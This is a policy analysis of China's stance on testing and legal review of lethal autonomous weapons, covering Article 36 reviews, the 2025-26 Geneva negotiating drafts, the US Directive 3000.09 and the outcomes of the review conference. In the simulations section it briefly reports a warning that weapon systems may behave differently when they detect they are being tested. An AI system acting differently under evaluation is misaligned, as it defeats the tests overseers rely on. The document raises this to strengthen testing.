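In 2016 China saw differences between states as a weakness of national reviews. By 2022 it accepted them as the natural result of each country's "national situation". The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because in 2022 China still contemplated a binding ban on unacceptable weapons and left only the acceptable ones to national measures. But hardly any weapon has all five characteristics of the unacceptable class, so nearly all would be left to national assessment, which China once thought inadequate for the task.

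### Tiers without a scale

China has asked for "tiered and categorized regulation" since 2021 but has not defined the tiers. In its 2022 paper, China said that rules should vary with "different scenarios and different degrees of autonomous capabilities", and that autonomy outside the "killing chain", as in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concerns. A government could build a scale from these two statements, with reconnaissance drones at the bottom, weapons that need approval for each attack in the middle, and weapons that attack in towns without approval at the top.

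Systems in the bottom tier can still cause harm. For example, an unarmed scout drone's software could report a bus as a tank, and a missile battery could fire at the coordinates. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Testers would then examine the drone's software and the battery together.

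Each state would also set its own tiers, so two states could both report that they had implemented tiered regulation while classifying the same weapon differently. One might put a ship's defence gun in the lowest tier because it fires at missiles, and the other might put it in the highest because nobody approves each burst.

### How test results enter a review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the duty to review a new weapon begins with its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. China therefore has to review new weapons now, even though it is not at war.

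A Chinese legal perspective that the ICRC published on its blog, *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019), divides the review into four questions:

- Does a specific treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, ban the weapon?
- Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
- Is it likely to have indiscriminate effects?
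- Is it compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

A lawyer can answer the question about treaties largely from the design documents. For an autonomous weapon, the question about indiscriminate effects depends on trials. Suppose testers send the reviewers these results for an attack drone:

| Setting | Encounters with civilian vehicles | Wrongful attacks | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
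|---|---|---|---|
| Desert track | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Farmland | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Town | 20 | 0 | 14% |

The last column is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. For *n* independent trials without a mistake, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The drone made no mistakes in testing, but the reviewers know far less about how it performs in towns. Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a weapon would be unlawful in "some or all circumstances", so the reviewers can approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use in towns until they have more test data. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so they must also decide whether 1 per cent is low enough.

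Khachatryan writes in *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that American reviewers reportedly restricted a planned loitering munition to open battlefields until its sensors could better tell combatants from protected people. In the 1990s the US Army cancelled an anti-personnel laser weapon after a review found it incompatible with the ban on unnecessary suffering. A review can therefore restrict or stop a weapon even when the government conducting the review is also paying for the weapon.

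Such cases may be unusual. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, see legal reviews as a critical way to keep these weapons out of situations where they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably, but they found limited state practice and no standard methods. Lawyers in two countries could therefore reach different conclusions from the table above, with no agreed rule for deciding between them.

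Software updates add to the work because, according to Khachatryan, American reviewers have to reconsider a weapon's legality after each major software build. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* deals with the hardest case, in which an army has to modify a weapon quickly because the enemy has learned to deceive it. A review that takes three weeks may be useless if the enemy changes its decoys every week. This problem partly explains why delegations argued in 2026 about which changes should require a new review.

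### What outsiders know about China's reviews

China has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1983. Article 70 of its National Defense Law affirms a general obligation to observe the treaties China has joined, as Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). But China has not published a detailed procedure for reviewing weapons. Outsiders can't readily find out which office conducts the reviews, whether its lawyers see the results of the PLA's performance and operational tests, or whether it has ever rejected a weapon.

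Some other governments have at least described their review procedures. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, sent governments a questionnaire and published accounts of how nine of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, review weapons. The UK government (2016) published its own description, along with an account of a 2015 forum where states compared how they meet the obligation to review weapons.

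China's absence from SIPRI's collection is weak evidence about its practice, because nearly all of the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I are missing too. According to Khachatryan, only a minority of the parties systematically review all new weapons. China may have a thorough procedure that it keeps secret, or it may review weapons only occasionally.

Some Chinese lawyers have asked for more than China's diplomats have. In the ICRC blog article, they call on states to develop national laws and procedures, "in particular transparency mechanisms", and say that countries advanced in AI should set an example. They also propose that states provide legal advisers to the people who design and program the weapons, and that a new convention set design standards. Such standards would reduce the discretion that China's 2022 paper leaves to each country. In *Study on the regulation of lethal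 autonomous weapons by international law*, written at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Pan considers a total ban unachievable and poorly justified, but wants a better review mechanism for lawful weapons that contain AI. These recommendations may reflect dissatisfaction with China's own procedure, but this is only a guess, because the lawyers address states in general.

Mako argues, more harshly, that China formally acknowledges its legal obligations but subordinates them to rapid modernisation. His evidence includes the Atlas drone swarm, which the state electronics company CETC demonstrated in March 2026 with one operator directing up to 96 drones. He found little public sign of the records needed to audit such a system, like logs that explain its decisions or documents from an independent legal review. This supports his finding that the process is opaque, but it is weaker support for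 his view of China's priorities, because a careful review that China kept secret would leave no public trace either.

Foreign buyers may be able to learn more. Article 36 also covers weapons a state acquires from abroad, so Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the protocol and builds Chinese CH-4 drones, has to judge for itself whether it can use them lawfully. It needs test data from the Chinese maker or its own trials to do that. Buyers of American weapons have a similar problem. Khachatryan explains that trade secrets and US export controls could keep European reviewers from examining the software of Fury, an autonomous aircraft made by Anduril. Rivals are even less likely than close allies to be able to see how a weapon chooses its targets.

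### Testing in American and allied texts

The best comparison for China's 2022 paper is a proposal six other states made to the same session of the GGE. In *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States listed "rigorous testing and evaluation" as a good practice, so that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". They wanted legal reviewers to understand a weapon's capabilities, limits, planned uses and likely effects. They also called for certification procedures covering "all likely or intended use scenarios", where feasible and appropriate.

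China's 2022 paper has no equivalent to any of these passages. An engineer could start a test plan from the allied text, because it gives the setting (realistic), the scope (likely and intended uses) and the question (whether the weapon works as anticipated). Limiting the scope this way also avoids the impossible task of testing a weapon in every situation. But the six states set no error rate, number of trials or confidence level, and because the text includes the words "where feasible and appropriate", a state could certify nothing and still comply.

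The six states and China hardly differ on who does the testing. The six states repeated that states are free to choose how they conduct legal reviews, a conclusion the GGE had reached by consensus in 2019 with China taking part. Exchanges of good practice are voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The six states' paper remained a proposal.

The US military's own rules are stricter. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires verification, validation and realistic testing to show that a weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions. The directive also requires new tests after a weapon changes, including through machine learning. Army Recognition's *US DoD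 updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive* stresses a further step: senior officials must review any autonomous weapon that is not exempt, once before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of its latest update. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that summer. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

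Washington also tried to spread its approach abroad through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). States that endorsed it agreed to test military AI rigorously, train their staff and build in safeguards. The testing is meant to cover well-defined uses over a system's whole life. For systems that keep learning, states should monitor whether critical safety features have degraded. China did not endorse the declaration, which is not legally binding. Just Security reports that the meetings and working groups behind it stopped when the US administration changed in 2025.

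| Text | Testing | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | Capacity for "assessment" | Each country | Position paper |
| China, 2022 | Evaluation criteria for autonomy and evolution "encouraged" | Each country | Working paper |
| Six states, 2022 | Realistic trials, certification of likely uses | Each country | Proposal |
| US directive, 2023 | Realistic trials against an adapting enemy, new tests after changes | US officials | In force, update ordered |
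| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous tests for defined uses, monitoring of learning systems | Each endorsing state | Meetings stopped |

China's 2021 and 2022 papers are vaguer than the US directive about what to test. An official could use the directive to refuse a weapon that had not been tested against an adaptive enemy, for example, but could not refuse one on the basis of either Chinese paper alone. The gap is partly due to comparing diplomatic papers with an internal order, and the PLA's internal rules on testing are far more detailed than anything China's diplomats have written. But if China now has a counterpart to the US directive, it has not publicized it widely.

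None of the five texts requires a state to show its test results to another state. A Chinese officer cannot learn from the directive how often an American drone mistakes buses for tanks.

### China at the military AI summits

China has also discussed these questions outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It endorsed the "Call to Action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Around 60 countries, including the United States, supported the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not, according to the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

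The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the attending countries agreed to its declaration, and that China and the United States did not. 45 states have since endorsed it, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that the declaration was the first REAIM document that neither power supported. Both countries also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

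Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the ministry's account of his remarks. Li again asked for "tiered and categorized management" and for weapons that always remain under human control. He also said China would "maintain policy transparency". China could keep that promise by publishing more position papers, since it does not extend to test results or legal reviews.

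The same newsletter summarises Jin Liang's explanation of why China did not sign. Jin says China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", feared locking in Western advantages, and wanted to keep room for its own development. Jin is a reporter for the Beijing Daily, a Party newspaper, and does not speak for the ministry, so this is at best an indirect guide to the ministry's reasons. The complaint about vagueness resembles China's objection to "human judgement" in 2016. It would be more convincing if China had offered more precise wording of its own on testing.

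Jin also gives a reason that applies to both powers. Military AI involves secrets, which makes any rule hard to verify, and each side fears that the other will break its promises. Jin calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated.

Testing fits this description only in part. If thorough trials delay a drone by two years, an army that skips them gets the drone sooner, but the drone may crash, obey a false signal or attack the army's own troops. An army therefore has selfish reasons to test for those faults even if its rival does not. It gains less from spending six months measuring how often the drone attacks buses in a foreign town. States are most likely to break a promise about testing where it protects foreign civilians, which is the part outsiders would most want to check.

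### Secrecy and a rival's doubts

There are good arguments for leaving assessment to each state. One is secrecy, since published test results would show an enemy how to defeat a weapon. Another is that countries have different needs. China develops and tests most of its own weapons, while a small country that buys 20 drones has no test range and must rely largely on the maker's data, so a single procedure would suit neither very well.

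The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) notes that some states proposed a special international body during the negotiations on Additional Protocol I. In the final text, the states instead left each party to determine the legality of its own weapons. China's 2022 position is therefore close to what its treaty partners have accepted since 1977.

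The objection is that self-assessment can't reassure a rival. Suppose a rival believes with probability *p* that a Chinese drone distinguishes civilians well enough to be lawful. China then announces that the drone has passed its review. A government with a good drone would always say so, but a government with a bad one might say the same, with probability *a*. By Bayes' rule, the rival should now believe that the drone is good with probability

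p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 1, the answer is still 0.5, so the announcement changes nothing. If foreign observers at the trials made a false announcement risky enough to lower *a* to 0.2, the answer would rise to 0.83. The same calculation applies when the Pentagon makes the announcement and Beijing doubts it.

This was roughly China's own argument in 2016, when it said national reviews could not settle the concerns about LAWS. Mako reaches a similar conclusion about all the major powers. In his first Lieber Institute article, he wrote that compliance rests mainly on national self-assessment, with only limited outside oversight from bodies such as the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court. Those bodies mostly act after an attack, and although they can investigate the damage, they can't easily reconstruct the software that chose the target.

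States could reduce the doubts without revealing a weapon's weaknesses. They could exchange methods, as China suggested in 2022, or have Chinese and Western military lawyers discuss their review practices, as Mako proposes. They could also publish the number of trials, the types of setting and the confidence level they require, while keeping the results secret. These steps would make a false announcement harder to sustain, though they would not prove that a particular drone is lawful. A government that had published a requirement of 299 trials in towns would have to explain to its own officials why it had run only 20.

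China could begin by publishing its review procedure, as the United Kingdom did in 2016. Describing which office reviews a weapon, at what stage and with what test data would give an enemy almost nothing to exploit. Secrecy, the usual argument, is a strong reason to withhold test results but a weak one to withhold the procedure, and China has not publicly offered another.

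## Testing duties in the text negotiated in Geneva

China's papers call for reliable weapons without explaining how to test them. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE was drafting testing duties, so China had the chance to support, change or oppose them. At the group's final session, China argued for a narrower definition of LAWS. According to published accounts of the final night, the United States and Russia weakened the testing provisions. Those accounts do not mention China.

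Much of the evidence comes from unofficial UN transcripts made by automatic speech recognition. They contain obvious errors, such as "laws" for "LAWS", so they are more reliable for what a delegation wanted than for its exact words. Delegations also did much of the bargaining in informal meetings closed to observers.

### The December 2025 draft

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE on LAWS, introduced the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024 and revised it several times. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions dated from November 2024 to September 2025. The version of 18 December 2025 had five numbered boxes, and testing was in the fourth. Under this draft, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its likely effects in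 different circumstances. The two ways to do so were training and "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".

An engineer could do more with this sentence than with anything in China's papers on autonomous weapons, because it gives a purpose, a method and a setting. The word "limitations" is especially useful. For example, if a drone recognised 96 of 100 vehicles at noon, testers could report that as a capability, but to describe a limitation they would also have to fly it at dusk and report that it recognised only 60. But the draft set no error rate, number of trials or confidence level.

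The text also only recommended testing. The fourth box listed measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". Reaching Critical Will reported that a few participants at consultations in January 2026 objected, saying that reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules.

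They got part of what they wanted. By September the chair had moved legal reviews into a separate paragraph, under which states "must" conduct them in accordance with their existing obligations. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, complained on 31 August about several paragraphs that had changed from "should" to "must". It listed the paragraph on reviews but not the one on testing, which suggests that testing was still a recommendation. If so, the text would oddly require a state to determine whether a drone can tell soldiers from civilians, but only advise it to run the trials that could settle the question.

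The December draft set a weaker requirement for stopping a weapon than China's papers did. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate LAWS "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Either measure is enough, so a munition without a radio link would comply if a timer destroyed it after 30 minutes, even though nobody could stop it before then. Testers would have to check the timer but not a radio link. Such a munition would not count as acceptable under China's 2022 paper.

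Under another clause, states were to refrain from making or stockpiling LAWS that they could not use lawfully. This was the closest the draft came to penalizing a failed test, since a drone that kept attacking buses in trials could not go into production. The chair removed the clause on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal but did not insist on restoring the clause.

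### "Realistic" and "representative" simulations

On 5 June 2026 the chair circulated a version without boxes, which became the draft final report in July. In August he added his own suggestions, which delegations debated at the last session. Testing was now in paragraph 40(a), and the suggested wording no longer included the word "realistic".

On the afternoon of 2 September, Australia asked the chair to put it back, arguing that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement, according to the United Nations transcript. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

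The United Kingdom doubted that simulations were always necessary and suggested adding "when necessary", since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. The objection is reasonable for a simple weapon that an army can afford to fire 300 times on a range. Spain would have accepted "testing and evaluation" alone.

The ICRC proposed a compromise based on the word "representative", which Mexico, Singapore and Panama accepted. To a tester, "realistic" and "representative" mean different things. A simulation is realistic if each scene resembles the real thing closely enough for the weapon to behave as it would outdoors. To check this, testers can fly a drone past 100 real vehicles, recreate the scenes on a computer and count how often the drone makes the same decision both times. A set of tests is representative if its mix of scenes matches the mix the weapon will meet in use.

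Suppose the drone wrongly identifies 1 per cent of vehicles by day and 10 per cent at dusk. If 95 per cent of the simulated scenes are in daylight, the error rate in the tests is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

If half its missions are at dusk, the error rate in use is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

Even if every scene in the simulator is perfectly realistic, the result is wrong by a factor of almost four. Testers need both words, but the ICRC's compromise would have replaced one with the other.

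The chair had also dropped "variable" before "environments". Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security jointly warned that this would allow testing in a narrow range of places. They proposed that testing should assess performance in "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method. This was probably the best wording proposed, because it would let a state choose between a simulator and a test range but require it to assess performance in both towns and deserts if it planned to use the weapon in both.

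INHR, which runs discussions among experts from countries with military AI, told the group on 31 August that testers should consider whether systems might behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. Unnaturally sharp shadows in a simulator, for example, could reveal that a scene is a test. An unrealistic simulation could therefore measure behaviour that the weapon shows only in tests.

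### Four adjectives in paragraph 40(c)

The December draft did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". All four concepts were in the June text, and Nigeria called them essential on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript. In March, Belgium had given a military reason for predictability, saying that commanders demand weapons with predictable and controllable effects because they will be held to account if something goes wrong.

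To test whether a weapon is predictable, one can ask trained operators to write down beforehand what it will do. Suppose they are right about 184 of 200 scenes. That sounds good, but if the drone attacks in 180 of them, somebody who wrote "attack" every time would have been right 180 times. A fairer score compares the operators with this lazy guesser:

(184 − 180) / (200 − 180) = 0.2,

where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on the guess. The operators hardly understand the drone at all.

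A tester needs to know the required function, time, conditions and probability to assess whether a system is "reliable". Singapore mentioned that delegations such as the United Arab Emirates kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the paragraph required, so the paragraph evidently did not set one.

Engineers call a system "traceable" if they can reconstruct its history, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. The United Kingdom explained that the term is not generally about finding the person responsible for a weapon. To check whether a drone is traceable in this sense, testers could pick 50 past attacks, give the logs to an engineer who was not there, and have her run the recorded images through the software version used in each attack. The drone passes if she gets the same decision it made each time. She can't reproduce the decisions if the drone learned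 in the field and nobody saved its parameters. A loitering munition also destroys its memory when it hits the target, so it would have to transmit the log first, possibly through jamming.

An explanation can sound convincing but be false. If the software reports that it recognised a tank by its turret, testers can cover the turret in the picture and run the software again. If it still reports a tank with the same certainty, it was relying on something else. Testers would then have to check whether true explanations help operators make better decisions, since a correct account of a million parameters would not help them.

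Turkey asked the chair to restore "adequately" before "predictable" and "reliable", and Australia, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom supported either that word or "sufficiently". No weapon is perfectly predictable, so states could not have complied with the rule without a qualifier. But a qualifier leaves open how predictable and reliable a weapon must be. Australia came closest to defining this, saying a weapon should be predictable and reliable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its effects comply with IHL.

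Other delegations objected that the four words were not terms of IHL. Utrecht University and its partner replied that predictability is implicit in the law, because a commander must be able to foresee an attack's effects to weigh the civilian harm. But they also thought the words were unclear, and preferred to convey their meaning through the rest of the text. In their view, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covered predictability, the clauses on testing and biased data covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapon covered explainability.

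Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the draft, so a proposed sentence said that states should keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. Its proponents said that the substance of paragraph 40(c) would survive in other places if the paragraph was not adopted.

The chair kept the disputed concepts in his draft of 3 September and explained what they meant there. The United Nations transcript shows that he also made two other changes that affect testers. He made "material" the standard adjective for a change to a weapon, because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. He also replaced the requirement to ensure that people understand a weapon with one that it "can be understood", since understanding is difficult to ensure. Testers could check the original requirement by examining the operators, but a state could meet the new one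 with an accurate manual even if nobody had read it.

He does not appear to have taken up the proposal on logs. He said the paragraph where logs would have belonged had been reduced to its essence and did not interfere in states' internal matters.

Most first reactions were favourable. South Korea and Canada could accept the draft as it stood, and Switzerland called it the minimum needed to go forward. Russia welcomed it but wanted further changes. The United States thought most of the remaining work concerned the law, and wanted the text to distinguish clearly between legal principles and everything else, an argument that could be used against the words "reliable" and "explainable".

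### The final night

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair suspended a brief public session on 4 September, proposed to "stop the clock" and called the parties back for 7:30 that evening. He therefore dates the report to 4 September, although the group adopted it in the early hours of 5 September.

On 26 September, The Washington Post described the last day of the talks, citing documents it had seen and three people familiar with the negotiations. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the story. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text and removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. They also removed a reference to ethics and a provision for people to review targets identified by AI. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly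 twice as many as many other countries. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a similar account but lists more removals. It says all four concepts disappeared from the report, along with references to design and development. It attributes the removals to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", without specifying whether others were involved. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

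| Subject | December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | States "should" conduct it | "Must", within each state's own obligations, on the last afternoon |
| Understanding the weapon | States ensure that people understand it | Its use and effects "can be understood" |
| The four concepts | Absent | In the drafts from June, gone on the final night |
| Making LAWS that states cannot use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Clause gone from 3 September |
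| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References gone |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Reference gone |

These accounts do not quote the adopted clause on testing, so it is unclear whether the clause kept "realistic", "representative" or any mention of simulations. A recommendation to test probably survived in some form, because Human Rights Watch does not list testing among the deletions and the chair later described a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. He said these measures rest on the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

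If so, the loss of "predictable" matters less than it seems, because nobody can understand a weapon's anticipated effects without being able to predict them. The loss of "traceable" is more serious. Without it and the proposed sentence on logs, a state could test a drone thoroughly before deployment and still lack the records needed to find out why it hit a bus. Losing the references to design and development also matters for testing, because engineers can most easily fix the faults a trial reveals during those stages.

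Pakistan's delegate had warned the group about this way of working in March, recalling the 2023 talks, when the chair asked tired delegates at one or two in the morning whether they could live with each passage. By the end they had deleted almost everything. In 2026 more of the text survived, including a characterisation of LAWS and an affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

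The Pentagon's own directive requires realistic trials, so a dislike of testing probably does not explain the American position. The Washington Post noted that several of the directive's provisions resemble those the diplomats removed, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for Xinhua. The United States may have been unwilling to turn a national policy into an international standard. It had also not published its updated directive by late September, so its diplomats may not have wanted to endorse wording that the Pentagon was about to change.

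### China's proposals on scope

On the morning of 31 August, the first day of the last session, China responded to the chair's request for comments on paragraph 25, which characterises LAWS. It warned against a scope narrow enough to leave loopholes or wide enough to hold back future technology. It then proposed two changes that would both have narrowed the scope.

The first was to delete a sentence under which a weapon still counts as a LAWS when a person has determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. China found the sentence vague and feared that it would cover human-controlled missiles. But it also covers a munition that is sent to look for any tank within 20 kilometres and selects one itself. Pakistan called such weapons the group's central concern.

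China's second proposal was to state that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Lethality is also the first of China's five characteristics of LAWS, and China agreed with Russia that the group's mandate required such a limit. Norway objected that this wording would cover only weapons meant for use against people. It argued that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armies can use for different purposes, and that a designer's intention is hard to prove.

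States would owe the testing duties only for weapons within the text's scope. Under China's wording, a government could exclude an autonomous anti-tank munition by describing it as designed to destroy vehicles, although the crew inside the tank would die. Testers also can't measure the intention behind a design, though they can put a target in front of a weapon and see whether it selects and attacks the target without help.

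Neither proposal succeeded. The chair immediately warned against removing parts of the paragraph. On 4 September he stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose. He also confirmed that a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category remains a LAWS. China still joined the consensus.

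The public transcripts of the afternoon of 2 September, the morning of 3 September and the short session on 4 September contain no Chinese statement on paragraph 40. This does not show that China had no view, because delegations had already debated the paragraph on the morning of 2 September and in an informal consultation on 18 August, and at least eight were still waiting to speak when the meeting of 3 September broke for lunch.

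China would have had good reason to defend the four words. It has asked for reliability in five texts at the UN, and in its 2022 ethics paper it also wanted AI to be "traceable" and "predictable". That paper was about AI in general, so China could drop the words from a text on weapons without strictly contradicting itself. Like every other party, China could have blocked the report under the consensus rule, but the group would then have lost the whole text. Arguing for "reliable" would have been a much smaller step. China may have done so behind closed doors, but nobody has reported it.

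Xinhua reported the deletions in an article by Tan, published the day after the Washington Post's. The headline blamed the United States and Russia, and the article listed "predictable" and "reliable" among the lost safeguards. It did not mention what the Chinese delegation had done during those 15 hours.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The week after the group adopted its report, the convention's parties met to prepare for the Review Conference. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said another round of discussions would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and asked for a new mandate that would keep the expert group a forum for discussion.

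China welcomed the report and supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the convention, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It hoped that the conference would agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step, but did not mention testing. Austria's proposal and Russia's could both fit that description of a mandate. China had not joined the 39-party statement, read out by Brazil on 31 August, that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

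By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold reported that a clear majority later that week backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on.

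Delegations also returned to their dispute over the law. Under one version of the text, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That wording would have favoured legal reviews, which Article 36 already requires of many states, over a testing standard. No existing treaty sets an error rate or a number of trials for an autonomous weapon, so a testing standard would have been a new rule, and a delegation could always have denied that it was necessary.

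Supporters of a treaty conceded several points during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold's account of the final decision gives neither a deadline nor a settled legal status.

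Løvold holds Russia and the United States responsible for this result and reports no Chinese objection to either the stronger or the weaker wording. The decision meets the condition China set in September, that the mandate be acceptable to every party. Under this mandate, any party can again propose that autonomous weapons be reliable, and could specify the function, conditions and probability that paragraph 40(c) left out.
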